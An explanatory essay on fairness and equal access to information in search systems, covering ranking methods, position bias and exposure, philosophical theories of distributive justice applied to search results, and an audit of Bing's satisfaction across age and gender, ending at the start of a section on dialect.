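# Fairness and equality of information access as a design goal for search systems

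## How a search system decides what people see

A search system is software that takes a query and returns a short, ordered selection from a collection too large for anyone to read through. Web search engines, library catalogues, job sites and online shops all work in much the same way. The selection affects how useful the answers are to searchers, the people who enter queries, and how likely publishers are to be found. A publisher here is anyone whose content the system can return, from a news site to a single author. Researchers who study fairness in search ask whether the system distributes these benefits justly and what a designer could do about it.

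*Fairness in Search Systems* (Fang, Singh and Tao, 2024) traces concern about unfair rankings to the 1970s, when the information scientists Cooper and Robertson discussed the problem without using the word "fairness". Ranking is the last step, however, and a search system makes many of its choices about what to show before then.

### From query to result list

A search system can return only the documents in its index, the stored and searchable record of the collection. Web search companies build this index by crawling, using programs that follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Google warns site owners in its *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* (updated August 2025) that not all pages make it through each stage and that it does not guarantee any page a place. It also groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to show. Fang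 and colleagues write that crawlers may favour popular pages with many incoming links, so a new or obscure site can be left out before anyone searches.

Next, the system scores the documents, and the older method is to match words. The system keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, and a formula turns the matches into a score. The standard formula is BM25. *Hierarchical BM25* (Deshpande and Sundararaman, 2026) describes it as a sum over the words of the query. Each word contributes a weight for its rarity in the collection, multiplied by a factor for how often it occurs in the document. That factor levels off, so repeating a word many times adds little, and a correction for length lowers the scores of long documents. If a tenant types "how to contest an eviction", the word "eviction" gets a large weight and "how" gets almost none.

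Matching on words can miss a relevant document if its publisher chose different words from the searcher. A leaflet headed "What to do if your landlord wants you out" may be just what the tenant needs, yet the only word it shares with the query is "to". Embeddings address this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system treats the query and documents as points in one space and looks for the documents nearest the query. Distance measures how unlike two texts are, and is commonly computed as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, which gives 0 when the lists point the same way. The idea behind embeddings goes back at least to latent semantic analysis, a technique from 1990. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues,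 2022), this technique let a document match a query through synonyms alone.

The system uses distance to estimate relevance, which is how well a document meets the need behind the query, and the estimate can be wrong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes from the antitrust case against Google, covers RankEmbed, a Google model of this type. According to the notes, RankEmbed is extremely fast and good on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. So a person with an unusual problem may get a worse answer than a person with an ordinary one, even though nobody intended it.

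Many systems run both methods and merge the lists. Deshpande and Sundararaman call this standard practice, but *PILLAR* (2026) notes that many simple systems still use embeddings alone, even though the major search software supports merging. The two methods seem to miss different things. In a test by the AI company Anthropic that *PILLAR* cites, adding BM25 to embeddings lowered the failure rate of the top 20 results from 3.7% to 2.9%.

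Careful scoring is slow, so the system then keeps only the k best documents from a quick first pass (the "top k") and scores only those carefully. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), on search over biology articles, has a typical design: BM25 and embeddings together retrieve a wide pool of candidates, and a heavier model reorders them. Google has worked the same way at a far larger scale. Search Engine Land's *Google may be about to widen the SEO playing field* quotes October 2023 testimony describing the process from Nayak, then Google's vice president of Search. Word lists cut the collection down to tens of thousands of pages. The system then scored those pages on signals such as topic, page quality and location, and extracted "the top few hundred". RankBrain, one of the machine-learning components that required more computation, processed only the final 20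 or 30.

A document that misses an early cut cannot appear in the results, however good it is. Sometimes the system never scores it. Deshpande and Sundararaman work with a billion documents, where a plain BM25 index takes about 400 GB and a search from disk takes 4 to 12 seconds. They sort the collection into about a thousand topical groups and search only 40 of them, about 4% of the documents, which cuts the time to about 300 milliseconds. On a smaller collection of 500,000 documents, searching 5–10% of the groups recovered 83–92% of the score of a full search. This trade-off is good for most purposes, but it disadvantages the documents in the groups that the system skips.

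People set many of these ranking parameters by hand. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim says almost every Google ranking signal is hand-crafted, with engineers looking at data, choosing a function and working out the threshold.

### Why sort by relevance?

The usual rule is the probability ranking principle, under which a system should order documents by their probability of relevance, highest first. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that certain assumptions justify it. Here, a relevance probability of 0.77 means that 77% of the people who issue the query find the document relevant.

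The argument for the principle is short. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, write the usefulness of a list as a sum over its documents:

usefulness = sum of (attention at the document's rank × relevance of the document)

If attention decreases down the list and a less relevant document sits directly above a more relevant one, swapping them raises the sum of attention times relevance across all documents. The increase equals the difference in attention times the difference in relevance. Repeating such swaps until no such pair remains puts the list in order of relevance, so no other order can have a higher sum.

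The proof holds only if its formula is right, and the formula adds up the documents one at a time. It assumes that each document contributes the same amount whatever else is on the page. This independence assumption fails in ordinary cases. For example, a second copy of a page that someone has just read is as relevant as the first but of no use to them. Robertson named this independent treatment of documents as the principle's major problem.

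### Position bias

Searchers look at high-ranked results far more than at lower ones, a tendency called position bias. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) cites an estimate that the first result on Google gets about 30% of all clicks, and adds that the pattern largely persists when the order of the results is reversed. The top result's advantage therefore can't come only from being the best result.

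*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) tested how position affects clicks, using ten million recommendations of related articles, some of them in shuffled order. In the digital library Sowiport, the top place drew 53% more clicks than it would have drawn without position bias. In JabRef, a reference manager, it drew 87% more. Clicks were rare in both systems; JabRef's top place got one on 1.276% of showings, against an expected 0.683%.

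Calculations involving position bias need a curve for how attention falls with rank. The common choice sets the attention at each rank to 1/log₂(rank + 1), relative to first place, which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for ranks one to five. The curve comes from Discounted Cumulative Gain, a widely used score for rankings, and is more a convention than a finding. On a page of ten results, it gives the first one 22% of the attention. That is less than the 30% of clicks the first result gets on Google, though clicks also reflect quality. A single curve also doesn't fit every search. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that the bias varies with the kind of information people want. Someone looking for a particular website presumably stops at the top, while someone weighing legal options may read further.

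Any curve of this shape turns small differences in score into large differences in exposure, the expected share of searchers' attention that a document receives because of its rank. Singh and Joachims give the example of six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 to the employers who search, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the groups' averages differ by 0.03. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places, with an average exposure of 0.71, and the women in the bottom three, with 0.39, which is 45% less. (The paper gives 30%, which is close to the absolute gap of 0.32.) Better estimates of relevance wouldn't remove the effect. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a system with a perfect model of relevance has to put the items in some order and break ties somehow.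 If two equally relevant documents take the top two places, the first gets an exposure of 1 and the second gets 0.63, and this gap recurs with every search unless the order changes.

Clicks can then reinforce the order. In the U.S. Department of Justice notes, Nayak describes an early Google signal that compared how often a link was shown with how often people clicked it. For a query like "currency conversion", the first link might be no better than the second, yet its position brought it more clicks, and the signal would have fed those clicks back into the ranking. A Google engineer built a version that corrected for position.

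### A tenant's search

An invented example lets readers compare ranking rules on the same numbers. A tenant asks how to contest an eviction, and only six documents in the collection are anywhere near the query. For documents A to E, relevance is one minus the distance from the query.

| Document | Distance | Relevance | Content | Searchers it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | General procedure | 60% |
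| B | 0.12 | 0.88 | General procedure | the same 60% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | General procedure | the same 60% |
| D | 0.28 | 0.72 | Public housing | 25% |
| E | 0.30 | 0.70 | Plain-language guide | 15% |
| F | 0.45 | none | Off topic | 0% |

Any one of documents A, B or C is enough for 60% of the people who send this query. Another 25% need D because they live in public housing, and the remaining 15% need E because they can't use a guide written in legal language. Everyone gets the same list and reads three results. A document is near enough to count as an acceptable answer if it lies within a distance r = 0.35, which includes A to E but not F.

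Ranking by relevance shows A, B and C. This list scores 0.90 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.631 + 0.80 × 0.50, or about 1.86, on the usefulness formula, and no other list of three scores higher. It serves 60% of the searchers, but the other 40% read three accounts of a procedure that doesn't answer their question or that they can't follow.

The failure comes from the independence assumption, since B and C serve only searchers whom A has already served. Replacing the distances with the true shares of searchers (0.60 each for A, B and C, 0.25 for D and 0.15 for E) would not fix it, because sorting by those shares still puts A, B and C on top. A tenant in public housing can find D by adding "public housing" to the query, but this only helps tenants who already know that different rules apply to them, and those who don't know arguably need D most.

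Small differences in relevance can produce large differences in the attention publishers get. B is only 0.02 further from the query than A but gets 37% less attention. D is 0.08 less relevant than C, which gets attention of 0.50, but D gets none because it is fourth and people read only three results. Swapping A and B would lower the usefulness of the list by only 0.007, less than half a percent. Rules that spread exposure rely on the fact that reordering results can shift a lot of attention between publishers while making the list only slightly less useful to readers.

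### Who has a stake

Searchers in this example may have their homes at stake. The publishers' stake is whether anyone reads them, and this query brings almost no readers to the legal aid group that wrote D. Ekstrand and colleagues stress how unequal the two positions are. A searcher can reword the query and try again, while a publisher has to wait for suitable searchers and has little control over the ranking. Publishers also compete for position because only one document at a time can rank first, whereas one tenant can get a good answer without taking anything away from the next.

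Another group is the people the documents describe, who may never have used the system. Ekstrand and colleagues call them information subjects. Their standard example is an image search for "CEO" that shows too many white men and so reinforces a stereotype about everyone else. In the eviction search, the information subjects would be the tenants and landlords whose cases the guides recount.

The operator runs the system, pays for the computing, earns any revenue and chooses the cut-offs. Searchers and publishers may each want only the best result for themselves. In Ekstrand and colleagues' view, fairness is therefore usually a constraint that the operator imposes because its own mission, regulators or interest groups call for it.

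## What equal access to information can mean

Everyone who sends the eviction query gets the same three guides, so the tenants have equal access to the results, but not to useful information, because the guides are useful to only 60% of them. A demand for equal access is incomplete unless it specifies what should be equal, among whom, and what distribution would count as fair.

### Equal what?

For a publisher, access starts with getting a document into the index. Ekstrand and colleagues cite research from the 2000s that found search engines under-indexed Chinese web pages. The document also has to be findable, meaning that some query a person might reasonably type will bring it up. Researchers score this as retrievability, which adds up how easily people can reach a document over many queries. The document then needs exposure. Finally, the person who opens it has to be able to understand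 and use it.

Each of these conditions depends on the ones before it, but none guarantees the next. A page can be in the index but rank 400th for every query it matches, so almost nobody will see it. The usual attention curve would still give that page 12% of the attention that first place gets, which is far too high, so calculations normally cut the curve off after the results people read. Similarly, a page with a perfect answer can rank first and get plenty of exposure, but it won't help a searcher who can't read its language.

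The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality similarly says that opportunities in general must be possibilities people can really take advantage of. It also points out that giving a sick person and a healthy one the same goods would be a mistake, because their claims differ. Giving all tenants the same list of search results is much the same mistake.

### Equal among whom?

Access can be equal among searchers or among publishers, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose the system rotates the five guides that are close enough to the query through its three places, so that each gets the same exposure. On some searches tenants will see A, B and C, the list that leaves 40% of them without an answer. If the system always shows A, D and E, every tenant finds an answer, but B and C get no exposure, even though they are closer to the query than D and E.

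On either side, equality can hold between individuals or between groups. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field, give a formula for each:

individual gap = |exposure of a − exposure of b|

group gap = |average exposure in group 1 − average exposure in group 2|

Suppose two regions have two publishers each. One publisher from each region alternates between first and second place, and the other two never appear. The regions have the same average exposure, so the group gap is zero, but within each region one publisher has an exposure of 0.82 and the other has none. Conversely, if individual fairness means only that equally relevant documents get equal exposure, a small difference in average relevance can lead to a large gap in exposure between groups, as it did for the job applicants in Singh and Joachims's example.

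Whether access looks equal also depends on which groups are compared. Zehlike and colleagues note that a list can have the right share of women and the right share of Black candidates and still have too few Black women. For searchers, an average success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed. A rate of 60% may mean that everyone's searches work six times in ten, or that the same 40% of people fail every time.

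### Five patterns of distribution

If a tenant searches on a phone that shows only two results, one page can no longer serve all three groups of tenants, so different ideas of a fair share lead to different pages of results.

Strict equality gives every group the same chance of a useful answer. Two guides can serve at most two of the three groups, so that chance can be at most two in three. The system achieves this by showing A with D, A with E, and D with E equally often.

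Sufficiency requires that everyone gets enough, and inequality above that level doesn't matter. If "enough" means a useful answer at least half the time, the system can always show A and alternate D with E.

Under priority to the worst off, a benefit counts for more when the person who receives it is worse off. The tenants who can't follow legal language are plausibly the worst off here, since they can use the fewest other sources. If helping one of them counts double, showing A and E scores 60 + 2 × 15 = 90, and showing A and D scores 60 + 25 = 85, so the system should show A and E. If the weight is below about 1.67 instead of 2, it should show A and D.

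Non-discrimination means not disadvantaging anyone on irrelevant grounds, such as a publisher's region or a searcher's ethnicity. Sorting results by relevance meets at least a narrow version of this standard, because it uses neither.

| Rule | Guides shown | General procedure | Public housing | Plain language | All tenants served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination (narrow) | A, B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
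| Strict equality | A+D, A+E, D+E in turn | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Priority (double weight) | A, E | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Sufficiency (half the time) | A+D, A+E in turn | 100% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Serve the most people | A, D | 100% | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The remaining pattern, proportionality to merit, makes more sense for publishers than for searchers. The relevance scores of the five guides add up to 4.00, so if merit means relevance, A should get 22.5% of the exposure and E should get 17.5%. Strict equality would give each guide 20%.

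Ekstrand and colleagues use the economist Moulin's distinction between two reasons for rewarding merit. Reward repays people for what they contributed, while fitness allocates resources where they will do the most good. Reward is a reason to give exposure to B, a guide almost as good as A, but fitness is not if the page already shows A, because adding B would help no one further.

### The levelling-down objection

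The two-in-three chance in the table is the best equal chance the tenants can have. A system that showed everyone two off-topic pages would also reduce the gap between groups to zero, but it would serve 0% of each group. In general, a system could equalise access by making the best results harder to find, which helps nobody.

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2012) illustrates the objection with eyesight. Suppose some people see well and others are partly blind. If inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if everyone became completely blind, even though this would be worse for every person. Many people find this conclusion impossible to believe.

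Designers can level down without meaning to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains how this happens with classifiers, systems that sort cases into categories. A typical fairness rule requires only that groups have equal rates of some outcome, such as an invitation to a cancer screening, so inviting nobody satisfies it as well as inviting everybody. Developers then choose the most accurate classifier that meets the rule. Reversing the decisions the classifier was least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these, so the most accurate way to equalize the rates is usually to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both did this. They also cite a study of image-recognition methods, most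 of which narrowed the gap between groups by detecting fewer true cases in every group.

Online advertising is closer to search, since an ad system also decides who sees what. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated platform that had to treat men and women equally when delivering high-stakes ads. When competition from other ads differed enough between the two groups, the platform did best by showing men fewer high-stakes ads without showing women more. A ban on reducing the total number of these ads prevented this and shifted the cost to the platform.

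*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar effect with real ads. Under a legal settlement, Meta had changed its system to reduce differences in which groups saw ads for opportunities such as jobs. The differences shrank, but advertisers' costs went up and people saw fewer of the ads.

The evidence from search itself is more ambiguous. Das and Lease (2019), in *A Conceptual Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Search*, rescored 129 sets of results that research teams had submitted to TREC-8, a 1999 search evaluation. Their fairness score measured how closely the mix of four news sources matched a target mix. The fairest set was also the least relevant, and the most relevant set scored only 0.12 out of 1 for fairness. Part of this may come from the scoring method, which added one imaginary document to each category before calculating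 shares, so an empty list would count as perfectly fair if the target was equal shares. Across all the sets, the fairness ranking had almost no relation to the relevance ranking, which is poor evidence for a general trade-off.

Priority and sufficiency escape the levelling down objection. On Parfit's Priority View, our reasons to benefit people are stronger the worse off those people are, and taking a good result away from someone benefits nobody. Parfit compares the worse off to mountaineers, who struggle to breathe because of their own altitude and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. But priority permits large inequalities, and Temkin objects in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that it allows vast increases in inequality for the slightest gain to the worse off.

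Sufficiency avoids this problem because hiding guide A from the tenants it serves doesn't bring anyone else up to the threshold. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a similar rule, which they call "levelling up", where a system must reach a minimum rate for every group. However, a pure sufficiency rule gives no reason to object when someone loses a good result but still has enough.

Proportionality and non-discrimination are less secure, since each compares one party with another. A system that hides good results from everyone alike doesn't discriminate. Proportional exposure can also fail, even though a page has a fixed number of places and any place one publisher loses goes to another. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) proves that weighting exposure by quality can, in some cases, both reduce searchers' benefit and increase inequality between items, compared with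 the paper's own method. It also shows that when a system recommends users to each other, as dating sites do, pursuing pure equality can leave every user with no benefit, including the worst off.

*What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill, 2008) offers one defense of equality, which is that equality is only one value among others. Two off-topic pages may be better in terms of equality but much worse overall, so no sensible egalitarian would choose them. O'Neill considers this reply definitive. Parfit thinks it misses the point, because the question is whether making everyone equally badly off is good in any way at all. Even so, he says the objection to equality has considerable force but isn't decisive.

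O'Neill also suggests that equality might be good because inequality can produce stigma, servility and domination. A society without these where everyone is at level 99 could therefore be preferable to a class-ridden one with half the people at 100 and half at 150. This seems a weak reason to hide search results from tenants, who rarely know what other tenants found. It is a stronger reason where better information gives one side power over the other, as it might give a landlord power over a tenant.

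Temkin instead attacks a premise that he thinks gives the objection its appeal. He calls it the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. He rejects it because it conflicts with other ideals, such as the idea that people should fare as they deserve. Parfit replies to such arguments that the objection doesn't need such a broad principle. Someone can believe that deserved punishment makes an outcome better without benefiting anyone, and still see nothing good in equal misfortune.

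Finally, levelling down can sometimes help someone when a good is positional, meaning that its value to a person depends on how much others have. *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014) gives the example of the soprano Maria Callas, who insisted on being paid one dollar more than an opera house's next best-paid singer. Her rivals could gain standing only if she lost it. The philosophers Brighouse and Swift argue that levelling down such goods can improve some people's absolute position, as described in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a Crooked Timber blog post about their paper. Freiman disagrees that positional goods give a robust reason to level down.

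Exposure is clearly positional for publishers, because its value to one publisher depends on how much the others get. Answers usually aren't positional for searchers, but they can be in a court case, where a tenant's guide is worth less if the landlord has a better one. The objection is therefore strongest when people aren't using the information to compete, which is probably true of most searches.

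### Ideas of equal opportunity in ranking methods

A ranking method also reflects some view of what makes a competition fair. Zehlike and colleagues classify published methods by their underlying idea of equal opportunity. Their survey covers rankings of people, such as university applicants, and they think fairness applies mainly to such rankings, so the search examples below are adapted from that setting.

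Under formal equality of opportunity, the best-qualified candidate wins, regardless of irrelevant traits such as social status. It does not correct for advantages candidates had before the competition. A search system that sorts guides by relevance, whoever published them, fits this idea. Formal-plus equality also requires that the test itself not favour any group. For instance, if wealthy students can pay for test preparation, an admissions test overestimates their potential and underestimates everyone else's. In search, this would rule out a relevance model that systematically underrated guides written in plain language.

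Other ideas go further by trying to correct for unequal starting points. Luck egalitarians hold that people shouldn't lose out because of circumstances they didn't choose. One method in this spirit ranks each group separately and takes the best from each. A search system might do this with publishers from different regions. Methods in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls estimate what candidates' qualifications would have been if equally talented people had equal prospects. A search system could similarly estimate how many incoming links a new site would have if it were as old as its rivals.

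In one of the survey's examples, eight people apply to a university, four of them women. The four applicants with the highest scores include one woman and have a total of 47 points. To match the share of women among the applicants, the university replaces a man who scored 10 with a woman who scored 8, and the total falls to 45. On the formal view, this is unfair to the man. A luck egalitarian who assumes that the scores reflect unequal circumstances can see it as a correction.

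Even methods that guarantee places to groups can differ in which members they select. In another example, four of twelve applicants get places, and the top four scores total 68. A rule requiring two men, two women and at least one White, one Black and one Asian applicant reduces the total to 53, but it passes over the best-scoring woman and the best-scoring Black applicants. A version that also balances the losses within each group includes the top woman and a top-scoring Black applicant, and lowers the total by just one more point.

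The survey classifies eight methods that rank people by a given score. Seven assume that score differences between groups come from biased measurement or unequal conditions, not from real differences in ability. It labels four of the eight methods luck-egalitarian and one Rawlsian, finds no category for two, and lists one as compatible with any idea.

Designers often leave these commitments unstated. Zehlike and colleagues call the classification "elusive" when a paper doesn't state its assumptions about how circumstances affect qualifications, and several of their luck-egalitarian labels depend on assuming that the goal is to make people's future prospects comparable. Many methods also combine fairness and usefulness in one formula, and in some of them, changing a setting moves the method from one idea of opportunity to another.

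Most methods that consider merit assume that the score measures it equally well for everyone. A search system can't rely on that assumption, because models like RankEmbed are weak on rare queries.

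## Whether searchers are owed equal access

A model that handles rare queries poorly gives some people worse answers than others, and a tenant facing eviction could lose their home as a result. Whether this is an injustice or only bad luck depends on whether anyone owes searchers equal access. The best-known argument for such a duty draws on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which describes how a fair society would distribute the things people need.

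### The argument from primary goods

Rawls gave the name "primary goods" to things that people need whatever they want out of life. His list has basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Information isn't on it. The argument for equal access adds it:

1. Some information is useful whatever a person's aims are, so it is a primary good.
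2. Principles of justice apply to the distribution of primary goods.
3. Search systems now distribute a large part of this information.
4. So the design of search systems is a matter of justice.

In *Equal access and social justice*, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven counts access to data relevant to a person's legitimate purposes as a primary good. He complains that most philosophers in Rawls's tradition have missed that the design of information systems shapes what people can do as much as schools and taxes do. Van den Hoven and Rooksby (2008) wrote *Distributive Justice and the Value of Information* with the digital divide in mind, citing United Nations figures that a person in a high-income country was more than 22 times as likely to use the internet as a person in a low-income one. They want society to distribute access to "informative objects", such as documents, where that access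 would be enough to produce knowledge.

In *The Epistemic Basic Structure* (2020), Kurtulmuş makes the fullest case that information serves any aim. People need knowledge to choose a way of life and to revise that choice if it was based on false beliefs. As citizens, they need to know how their government is performing and how other people live. Kurtulmuş adds that more of the other primary goods can't make up for a lack of knowledge. That seems too strong, since a tenant with enough money can hire a lawyer to do the searching. But if money can make up for bad search results, equal access matters most to people without money.

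### Which information qualifies

Few people think that justice covers every answer to every query. In *The Rawls-Tawney theorem and the digital divide in postindustrial society*, Duff (2011) counts only certain categories of information as primary goods, and his examples of important information are electoral data, news and science. In an earlier essay, *Neo-Rawlsian Co-ordinates* (2006), he calls his position "moderate information egalitarianism". Equal shares are the starting point, but some people may have more if the inequality benefits everyone, especially the worst off. This is Rawls's "difference principle" applied to information. On this view, a legal database that only lawyers can search might be acceptable if it left tenants better defended, but not if only landlords could afford the lawyers.

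Duff also reports a dispute about whether the difference principle helps the worst off. Philosopher of information Don Fallis defends it as a goal for policy on the digital divide. Elizabeth Hendrix thinks it permits economic differences that hurt the worst off, and cites underfunded information technology in schools in poor parts of the American South. Her example looks more like a failure to follow the principle, because it's hard to see how the underfunding benefits those schools.

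Kurtulmuş and Irzık (2017), in *Justice in the Distribution of Knowledge*, use a test instead of a list of categories. People have a claim of justice to knowledge if it bears on their life plans or the common good, and if they depend on society's institutions to get it. They have no such claim to knowledge of whether it is raining, because anyone can look outside. A factory owner has no such claim to knowledge of a cheaper way to build a gadget, because that knowledge loses value when competitors have it too, and the owner can pay for it and recover the cost.

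Information about how to contest an eviction passes this test fairly easily, though it isn't one of Duff's examples. The fit isn't perfect, because legal information can also be positional, but tenants can't recover the cost of legal research by selling more products, and that seems the more important part of the distinction.

Kurtulmuş argues for an equal opportunity to acquire knowledge, with exceptions for other demands of justice and for an efficient division of labour, so scientists may have better access to science. On this view, a searcher who has a good guide on the screen and decides not to read it has no complaint. He doubts that sufficiency could replace equality in every case, because he sees no principled way to decide which facts people need to know and how certain they need to be. He adds that political influence depends on how much people know compared with others.

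His doubt about thresholds has less force against search designers. They only have to decide whether, for example, a tenant who asked how to contest an eviction got something usable, not how much a citizen should know about the world.

### Copying and scarcity

Giving someone a web page, unlike giving them money, doesn't leave less for anyone else. This matters to the first premise because much of the theory of fair shares assumes that there isn't enough for everyone.

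In *Epistemic Value Theory and Information Ethics*, Fallis (2004) illustrates the difference with a simple model of copyright in which numbers represent how much each of three people knows.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak copyright | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Strong copyright | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Strong copyright with library lending and fair use | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.7 |

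Under weak copyright, information spreads freely but authors have less reason to produce it. Strong copyright leads to more information, but persons 1 and 3 can't afford much of it. Strong copyright is therefore better if the average is what matters, and weak copyright is better if the least informed have priority. Libraries and fair-use rules, which let people borrow books and copy chapters, may avoid this choice, because nobody does worse under that policy than under either of the others. Fallis warns that such a policy won't always exist. He also finds it implausible to prefer the row of fives to the last row for the sake of equality, which would be levelling down.

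A search system can copy a document for every searcher, but a results page has a limited number of places. Sometimes a better choice of results avoids the problem this limit creates, as showing A, D and E does for the tenants. On the phone with room for only two results, no choice avoids it, and the designer has to decide how to divide the places. So copying weakens the case for strict equality, but fair distribution still matters.

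### The ability to use what one finds

The tenants who can't follow legal language have perfect access to guide A as a document, and it does them no good.

Kurtulmuş and Irzık make a related criticism of van den Hoven and Rooksby. People need more than access to documents in order to know something. Someone has to do the research, someone has to spread the results in a form people can understand, and people need enough education to take them in. In the eviction case, a legal aid group has to write the guide on public housing, the search system has to return it, and the tenant has to be able to read it. A society could spread documents perfectly evenly and still leave many people ignorant because they lack the skills to understand them or because nobody produced what they needed.

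Schools would have to provide most remedies for missing skills. Kurtulmuş and Irzık propose that schools teach scientific and numerical literacy, critical reasoning, computer skills and some knowledge of cognitive biases. A search company can't do much about this, but it can make a search require less skill by ranking guide E where the tenants who need it will see it.

The first premise therefore needs rewording. The primary good is the opportunity to know something, and documents are a means to it. This change makes the argument more convincing, but it also makes equality harder to check, because identical result lists are no longer proof that searchers have equal opportunity.

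### Whether a private company owes it

Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions, not to each association within it. He thought that even universities and learned societies had no duties of justice specific to them, only those that bind every association. A search company could say the same of itself, and add that people are free to use another search engine.

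Kurtulmuş replies that Rawls's principles were fine but his picture of society is out of date. When Rawls wrote, universities had generous public funding, and nobody used social media. Kurtulmuş describes an "epistemic basic structure", the institutions that most affect people's opportunity to gain the knowledge they need. He includes search engines, along with schools, libraries and the media. As evidence of search engines' power, he cites Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's finding that altering search rankings can change the voting preferences of undecided voters.

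However, what the institutions owe together doesn't determine what each of them owes. Kurtulmuş stresses that what people know depends on how the institutions work jointly, so there may be no single actor to blame when the public ends up misinformed. His remedies are mostly background measures, such as public funding for research and limits on concentrated media ownership. He offers no rules for ranking results, and he sets online media aside because they are still changing. This restraint comes partly from the worry that a state pursuing fair access would end up running a ministry of truth. A law that dictated rankings might require officials to decide what is true, which background measures don't.

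The argument therefore supports a duty on society more firmly than on any one company. A government could meet part of that duty with public libraries or a good legal advice site. A search company's share of the duty presumably grows as searchers depend on it more. One search engine's failure to show tenants the guide on public housing matters little if they have five ways of finding it, but a great deal if nearly everyone uses that engine.

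The information ethicist Anna Lauren Hoffmann raises a different objection in *Beyond Distributions and Primary Goods* (2017). She argues that work applying Rawls to information has concentrated on who gets how much of it, and has paid too little attention to self-respect and to how people build the systems. The point about self-respect is awkward for Rawlsians because Rawls himself counts the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods. Suppose two tenants both reach guide E, but one gets it at once and the other only after the system has repeatedly "corrected" her dialect. Counting useful answers treats the two tenants as equals, but most people would say that the system had treated the second one worse.

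The objection also concerns how people build the systems, since engineers choose the training text and the judges of relevance long before there are any results to distribute. Van den Hoven's remarks on design partly answer this. Neither part of the objection is a reason to reject the argument from primary goods, but equal success rates wouldn't satisfy Hoffmann and probably shouldn't satisfy a designer either.

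### An audit of Bing

In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues examined whether a large search engine served people equally. Most of them worked at Microsoft, which runs Bing, so they could use its internal records. They analyzed two weeks of logs from February 2016, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people in the United States. The users had stated their age and gender when they registered, and the researchers excluded anyone whose search history suggested a different age or gender.

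Search engines rarely ask people whether they are satisfied, so the researchers used four behavioural measures: how often people rephrased a query, how many results they clicked, how many clicks led to more than 30 seconds of reading, and "graded utility", a modelled estimate of satisfaction. Older users did better on all four. Men and women scored about the same.

The raw comparison by age isn't fair because the groups issued different kinds of queries. Among older users, 30% issued navigational queries, which look for a particular website and are easy to answer, compared with 13% of younger users. Younger users issued rare queries more often (39% compared with 30%). A gap in the scores could therefore come from worse service or from harder queries.

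One way to correct for this is to compare only near-identical searches. The researchers kept navigational queries that every group had issued at least ten times, and only those page views where people saw the same top eight results and ended on the same page. This cut the data to 1.2 million page views, and most of the age gap disappeared. The comparison is strict, but it includes only searches that ended in a successful click on the usual result, so it leaves out people who gave up or needed something unusual.

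A statistical model let the researchers keep harder and less common queries. For graded utility, it has the form

expected score = intercept + slope × difficulty of the query

with a separate intercept and slope for each combination of age, gender and topic. If two groups get different scores for equally difficult queries on the same topic, the difference shows up in these numbers. Older users still came out slightly ahead, and for clicks that led to longer reading, their lead was bigger on difficult queries. Gender again made little difference.

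The researchers compared 2.7 billion pairs of page views, each from two people in different groups who entered the same query. They counted one person as more satisfied only when the gap in behaviour was too large for ordinary differences between groups to explain. The older person was more likely to be the more satisfied one, but only slightly, with all the probabilities close to 0.5.

A smaller test on a competing search engine, using a week of data from 2011, showed the same slight pattern. Mehrotra and colleagues think this is evidence against unequal service, because the two companies developed their systems independently. Older people may read more slowly in some situations, which would make them more likely to pass a 30-second threshold. This is plausible, although two engines that both learned from their users' clicks could also have acquired the same bias.

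The audit's results for age and gender are fairly encouraging. It did not compare users by language, because the researchers restricted the data to English-speaking users in one country to keep language from confounding the results.

### Dialect, fluency and language

The most direct evidence on dialect is *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), which tested six retrieval models on health queries, comparing those in African American Language with those in White Mainstream English (the paper's term). The models were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each query 1 if the right document comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, then averages over all queries.

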